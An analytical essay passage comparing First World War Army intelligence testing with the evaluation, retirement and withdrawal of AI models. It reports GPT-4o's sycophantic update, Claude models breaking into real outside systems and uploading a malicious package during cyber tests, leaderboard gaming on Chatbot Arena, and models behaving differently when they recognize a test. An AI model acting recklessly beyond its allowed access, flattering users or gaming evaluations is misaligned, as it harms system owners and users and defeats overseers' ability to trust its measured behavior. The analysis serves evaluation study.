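A development battalion let the Army see what a man whose fitness was in doubt could do before it decided whether to keep him. Yerkes described such men in January 1919 as "suited only for selected assignments". Officers had to try the men at actual work to learn which assignments suited them.

Bailey thought that men with mental defects were useless for military service and that the Army should not accept them. Yet he estimated that about a third of this class could ordinarily reach half of normal efficiency with training, and that 73 percent of those in institutions did useful work. He added that the training had to be long and highly specialized.

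If a third of the 9,432 men recommended for development battalions had reached half of normal efficiency, about 3,100 men would have done the work of about 1,600. Whether that made the battalions worthwhile would have depended on the staff and time needed for training, which no intelligence score measures. They would have been worthwhile if a few sergeants could train the men in two months, but not if training took hundreds of officers away from other recruits for a year. Many of the men in the battalions had milder difficulties than the people Bailey was describing, so the results may have been better than this estimate.

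Bailey reported that examiners passed more "feeble-minded" men than men with any other nervous or mental condition. These men then served in ordinary units, so the Army could have compared their records with those of other privates to test whether men like them were really useless. The comparison would still have left out the men the Army had discharged, who were probably less able on average.

### Men who caused trouble

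One purpose of the testing was to examine troublesome men after a complaint. Officers sent the psychologists men who had broken rules or could not learn to drill. The psychologists also examined men who failed to make progress in the YMCA's camp reading classes. According to the handbook, examiners always tested these men individually.

A test can be much more informative about such men because a larger share of them are unfit. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 men whom officers refer are unfit. The same illustrative group test would catch 180 of them and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 fit men, so it would be right about 82 percent of the men it flagged, compared with only 8 percent when the Army gave it to everyone.

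This makes the test look better than it probably was, because the men were in trouble when they took it. A man who was ill or angry might score badly for the same reason he drilled badly. His low score would then add little to what his sergeant had already reported.

Low ability was also only one possible cause of trouble. Carl Murchison, who was both chief examiner and morale officer at Camp Sherman, Ohio, later compared Alpha scores among prisoners across the country. The Military Psychologist reports that people convicted of embezzlement had a higher median score than people convicted of assault and battery. Embezzlers usually need a job that involves handling money, and such jobs tend to go to people with more schooling, so the difference is unsurprising. Low scores would therefore be a poor way for an army to identify dishonest men.

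The useful result of an examination was therefore the cause of the trouble, because different causes called for different responses. The same is true when an AI model causes trouble:

| Cause | Response for a soldier | Response for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instructions | Instruction in a language he knows | Clearer instructions |
| Too little ability | Simpler work | Simpler work or a stronger model |
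| A problem outside his or its control | Medical treatment or a different sergeant | Repairs to the software or data around it |
| Disregard for the rules | Discipline | Retraining, fewer permissions or withdrawal |

### Retiring a model and withdrawing one

Developers usually retire a model because a newer one is better or cheaper to run, and withdraw one because it behaves badly. Retirement doesn't necessarily mean the model was faulty. Similarly, after the armistice, the Army sent most of its soldiers home, including men graded A, because it no longer needed them.

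Scores are more useful for deciding whether to retire a model than whether to withdraw one. If a new model does better at nearly everything and costs no more, a developer has a good reason to stop running the old one. But some skills are specific to one task, so the old model can still be better at a particular task even when the new one is clearly better overall. A user whose work depends on that task would be right to object.

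A removal can also rest on weaker evidence if it is reversible. A discharged soldier might take another job or move away, but a developer that keeps a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can run it again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Even a reversible withdrawal harms users who depend on the model while it is unavailable.

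### GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though the update's test results were good. The updated model, released on April 25, flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had done well in its standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favorable results than to the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

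A rule of withdrawing models with low scores would not have caught the update, because its scores were not low. Users' approval was also a poor guide, since people often enjoy flattery. The testers' vague unease was better evidence, much as a sergeant might notice something wrong with a recruit who scored a B. But testers may have similar doubts about many updates that turn out well, so one case does not show how often a developer should act on them.

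The later dispute began in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-5 did better on most benchmarks, but many users protested that they preferred the older model's warmth, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Roughly 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, and 0.1 percent of them would be about 800,000 people. The percentage also understates demand, because users without a subscription could no longer choose the model.

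Some of the qualities that users valued in GPT-4o were also reasons to remove it. People who sued OpenAI in 2025 alleged that long conversations with the model had contributed to users' delusions and suicides. A user who valued its warmth and a parent who feared its influence might have been describing the same trait. GPT-5's higher benchmark scores had little to do with their disagreement. To settle it, OpenAI would have needed evidence about what happened to people who used each model for months, including people who were already vulnerable.

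### Examining models that broke into outside systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is a modern counterpart to the examination of troublesome soldiers. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

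Low ability was clearly not the cause, since a weaker model might not have managed the break-ins. The incidents involved both false instructions and a fault in the test setup, but Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behavior misaligned. A company that examined only the instructions and the setup might have corrected the setup and kept the models as they were.

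That judgment seems reasonable. The false instructions explain why the models began their attacks, but they do not excuse ignoring later signs that the systems belonged to someone else. A locksmith who is told a house is an empty training site may be excused for forcing the first door, but he should stop if he finds a family eating dinner inside.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. This matters for the choice between repair and withdrawal, because a developer can correct a reckless model more confidently if the records of its actions are accurate. Concealment would also give the developer less reason to trust any later examination. But Anthropic was examining its own products and had a commercial interest in finding a fault it could repair. An outside examiner with the same records would have been a useful check, as the psychiatrist could be for the Army's psychologists.

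One confirmed incident also means more for a model than for a soldier. If a private broke into a store, his captain learned little about the other men in the company. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one copy is probably present in all. Withdrawing the model removes every copy, including those doing useful work. A developer therefore has a stronger reason to act on a single incident and more to lose if it has misread the cause.

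A developer can also look for the cause in a way the Army couldn't, by returning a model to the situation just before a break-in, changing one thing and running it again hundreds of times. If the break-ins stopped when the testers removed the claim that everything was simulated, the instructions would be the likely cause. If they continued even with clear warnings that the systems were real, the developer would have good grounds for restricting or withdrawing the model, however well it had scored.

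## Does a score stay sound when many decisions hang on it?

A recruit who wanted a commission had a reason to score high on the Army tests, and one who wanted to go home had a reason to score low. Every decision the Army based on the rating gave more men a reason to influence it. The Army's psychologists took precautions against this during the war. After the war, schools, employers and writers on immigration put the tests and scores to new uses, often with little evidence that the tests or scores were suited to those uses.

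### Coaching and faking in the camps

The committee that designed the tests in 1917 wanted them to resist coaching, cheating and malingering (faking low ability), according to *Procedures in employment psychology*, a later handbook for employers. The handbook also recommends alternative forms of a test to protect against coaching and cheating. The forms should be equally difficult, and scores on any two should correlate at more than 0.95.

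Alpha had five forms. If a camp used them equally often, a man who had memorized the answers to one had a one-in-five chance of being given that form. But every form had the same eight kinds of question, so a man who had practiced analogies or number series would have had an advantage on any of them. Recruits had little time to practice in camp, because examiners tested them during their first two weeks.

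A little coaching could have changed many grades near a cut-off. Suppose scores followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 40 points and 4.5 percent of men earned an A. If coaching added five points to every score, about 5.8 percent would earn an A, and more than a fifth of those men would not have earned it without coaching.

Faking low ability was harder, because a man who failed both group tests still had to deceive an individual examiner, and some examiners had training on malingering. About one in 200 of the men tested were recommended for discharge, so at most that share got a recommendation by faking. That figure does not show how many men tried or how many the examiners caught, so it is weak evidence that the checks worked.

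It probably also helped that no grade settled a man's future by itself, so he had less to gain from coaching or faking.

### Schools and employers

In their 1920 handbook, Yoakum and Yerkes called the group test "a dangerous method in the hands of the inexpert", a warning the journalist Walter Lippmann quoted in *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (1922). They added that they had not prepared the test for civilian use and that it suited other purposes only within limits.

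Civilian use had already begun. In October 1919 Ohio State University gave Alpha to nearly all of its 6,000 students. Brigham wrote that schools and industries had obtained excellent results with group tests "from the standpoint of test administration". This shows that a university could test thousands of students quickly, but not that the scores improved its decisions. To show that, the university would have had to compare the scores with a measure such as the students' later grades.

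In 1924 the psychologist Fred Kuhlman wrote that intelligence tests "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year" (quoted in Facing History and Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*).

### Lippmann and Terman

Lippmann published six articles in the *New Republic* in October and November 1922 in response to a claim that the average American adult had a mental age of about fourteen. Lothrop Stoddard, a white supremacist who wanted government by a racial elite, had taken the claim from writers who drew on the Army results.

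Lippmann called it nonsense to say that the average adult is less intelligent than the average adult. The Stanford-Binet standard for adults came from a few hundred Californians at most. When a far larger sample of soldiers fell below it, he argued, the sensible response was to correct the standard.

Terman (1922) replied in *The Great Conspiracy* that the finding did not depend on the Californians. Psychologists had given the Army tests to large groups of schoolchildren, and on every test the average soldier scored below the average fourteen-year-old. This answers Lippmann's point about the sample. But the children were still in school and many of the men had left years earlier, so the comparison does not show that a fourteen-year-old would do better at a man's work.

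Lippmann also attacked the use of the A grade to estimate how many Americans were talented. The Army wanted about 5 percent of recruits for officer training, and the psychologists set the time limits so that no more than about 5 percent of an average group would finish. About 4.5 percent then earned an A. Lippmann argued that the psychologists could have doubled that share by allowing more time, so it could not show how many Americans were talented.

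Terman answered with an experiment in which 510 men were scored at both regular time and double time. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.965, and he concluded that the top 5 percent would be almost exactly the same men under both time limits. That somewhat overstates the overlap, because if the scores were normally distributed, about 78 percent of the men in the top 5 percent at regular time would also be there at double time.

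The experiment is still good evidence that the time limits had little effect on how the men ranked, which is what mattered for choosing officer candidates. But it does not answer Lippmann's objection, because a correlation stays the same if every man gains twenty points, even though many more men would then pass 135 and earn an A. The score could therefore be sound for ranking recruits but useless for estimating how many Americans were talented.

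Lippmann and Terman agreed on more than their tone suggested. Arnold-Forster, in *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy*, notes that both thought the tests could help schools place children in suitable classes. Terman conceded that the tests measured native ability "plus other things", though he thought native ability counted heavily. Arnold-Forster also finds errors in Lippmann's articles, including his failure to recognize how much the Army tests owed to Terman's scale.

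Lippmann and Terman differed most over the danger that people would use a low score to mark a child as permanently inferior. Lippmann feared this would happen. Terman agreed that people could use scores this way but insisted that "they simply aren't." Yet in the same article he compared the average scores of Portuguese and Japanese children in California to ridicule the idea that upbringing explained such differences.

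Lippmann proposed "specific tests for specific purposes", with separate examinations for artillery officers, divinity students and branch managers in the rubber business. This may be more separation than necessary, since one test can serve two purposes if there is evidence for each.

### Brigham's book and the immigration law

In his 1923 book *A Study of American Intelligence*, Brigham used the scores of about 81,000 native-born, 12,000 foreign-born and 23,000 Black soldiers. To compare men who had taken different tests, he used a "combined scale" that turned results from Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations into one number.

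Among foreign-born men, average scores rose with the number of years they had lived in the United States. One explanation is that men who had been there longer knew more English and were more used to American schools and printed forms. Brigham instead concluded that each new group of immigrants was less intelligent than the one before. To tell which explanation was right, he would have had to retest the same men after some years in the country, but he compared different men who had arrived at different times.

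Brigham then estimated the share of "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" blood in each European country and ranked the three supposed races by intelligence. He admitted making those estimates as "a novice in the field of anthropology". The book's sponsor, Charles W. Gould, had recently published an argument for "pure-bred races", and Brigham called him mainly responsible for the whole work.

Yerkes wrote the foreword in June 1922, two years after warning that Alpha was not meant for civilian use. In it, he recommended the book to lawmakers and wrote that its author presented "not theories or opinions but facts".

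The anthropologist Franz Boas soon attacked Brigham's claim that earlier Italian immigrants were superior to recent ones, according to JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. Horace Mann Bond, director of education at Langston University, reviewed Brigham's book in 1924. In a passage reproduced in Facing History and Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, he wrote that the test results had often become material for propaganda, and urged Black students to learn every detail of how the tests worked.

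Brigham withdrew his conclusions in his 1930 paper *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups*. His technical reason was that the parts of Alpha did not measure a single ability well enough to justify adding their points. He argued that merging Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations into one scale and treating equal scores as equivalent made even less sense. He also concluded that a test in English could fairly compare only people with an equal chance to learn English.

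Brigham's point about language is stronger than his point about adding scores, since Alpha and Beta seem to have ranked men on much the same ability. A test of one ability can still be unfair to some groups. If poor English lowers every immigrant's score by fifteen points, they will still rank in the right order among themselves, but their average will be fifteen points too low.

Scholars still disagree about Stephen Jay Gould's claim that the Army data influenced the Immigration Act of 1924. The law based its quotas on the 1890 census, which sharply reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe. A passage reproduced in the blog post *From Wikipedia* (2014) supports Gould with the claim that the eugenicist Harry Laughlin used Brigham's book effectively in Congress.

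Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein argued in 1983 that Congress had paid almost no attention to intelligence tests when it passed the Immigration Act of 1924. In a 2011 Econlib post, a writer who rejects the IQ argument for restricting immigration recalled suspecting that the tests had led to the law, then changing position after reading their article.

The timing supports Snyderman and Herrnstein, because Congress passed its first national immigration quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. The law would probably have passed without the Army data, though the data may have made prejudice look scientific to some of its supporters.

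### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard.

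Choosing the best of several results raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good. If random error has a standard deviation of *σ*, then

*expected best score = true score + k × σ*

Here *k* is the same number used to calculate the gains from assigning soldiers to jobs. It rises from 1.54 for ten versions to about 2.0 for 27.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by luck.

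They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is more than twice its typical error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

Their simulations are less convincing. In one place they give a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. By the formula above, these gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively.

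Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the researchers had picked the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. They did, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from the error.

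Arena promised to state explicitly that any developer may test several versions. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the gain that comes from luck, but not the gain from choosing the version that voters like best. Arena considers that choice useful because it helps developers find their best models. This is reasonable if a buyer wants what the voters want, but less so if the buyer needs accurate accounts.

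The software developer Simon Willison thought that Arena's first replies missed the main problem. If a company can test dozens of versions and hide all but the best, it has an incentive to game the ranking. The public also doesn't learn how often the company's attempts fail.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Some of their disagreement is about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for the share of open models, but the researchers' similar figure of 8.9 percent covered only fully open-source models. Adding the models whose weights anyone can download brings their total to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's 40.9 percent.

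### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on the test's questions or on similar ones. When test questions appear in training data, researchers call it contamination. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of similar questions by training versions of a model with the same budget but different shares of Chatbot Arena data. When that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Gains on other tasks were limited.

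Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard. The result still shows that a developer can more than double one score without improving the model much elsewhere. A company that used the score to choose a model for different work would be misled.

### High scores for sales and low scores for hazards

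A developer can want both high and low scores from the same model. A high score on a cybersecurity test may attract customers who want to secure their networks. But under safety frameworks like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a developer whose model scores above a hazard threshold may have to add safeguards, which cost money and may delay the release.

A developer can get a low hazard score by testing less thoroughly, without teaching the model to fail. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10 percent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably report failure, while one who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one success. A developer could honestly report the best of 27 versions to its customers and a single failed attempt to its safety committee, giving them very different impressions of the model's ability.

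Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so a low hazard score does not always predict what a model will do in use.

The Army had less trouble of this kind because the psychologists who gave the tests did not gain or lose from any one man's grade. Having an outside organization run hazard tests would restore some of that independence, but it would help only if the outsiders had enough time, tools and access to test thoroughly.

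### What fresh and private tests can fix

Many evaluators try to prevent gaming by keeping their questions secret or replacing them regularly, much as the Army used five forms of Alpha. This helps with some problems more than others:

| Problem | Does a fresh or private test help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the exact questions | Yes, if the questions stay secret | Regular replacement of questions |
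| The developer trained it on similar questions | Only a little | Trials on the buyer's own work |
| The developer published only its best result | No | Publication of every result |
| The tester made too little effort to find a hazard | No | An outside tester with enough time and access |
| Nobody checked the score against the decision | No | Records of what happened after similar decisions |

Chatbot Arena shows the limits of using new questions. Its users write new requests every day, but developers could still choose among private versions of their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects that are popular there.

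If an evaluator keeps everything private, outsiders cannot find faults in its tests and have to trust its competence and independence. The audit of APEX-SWE, the set of software engineering tasks, could expose weak tests only because the tasks were public. An evaluator can reduce the need for such trust by publishing retired questions and the models' answers to them, though buyers may already have acted on the scores by then.

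New questions also cannot make up for missing evidence about whether a score suits a particular use. Brigham's mistake did not depend on leaked answers to Alpha. Fifty new forms of the test would have given him much the same averages, because recent immigrants would still have known less English.
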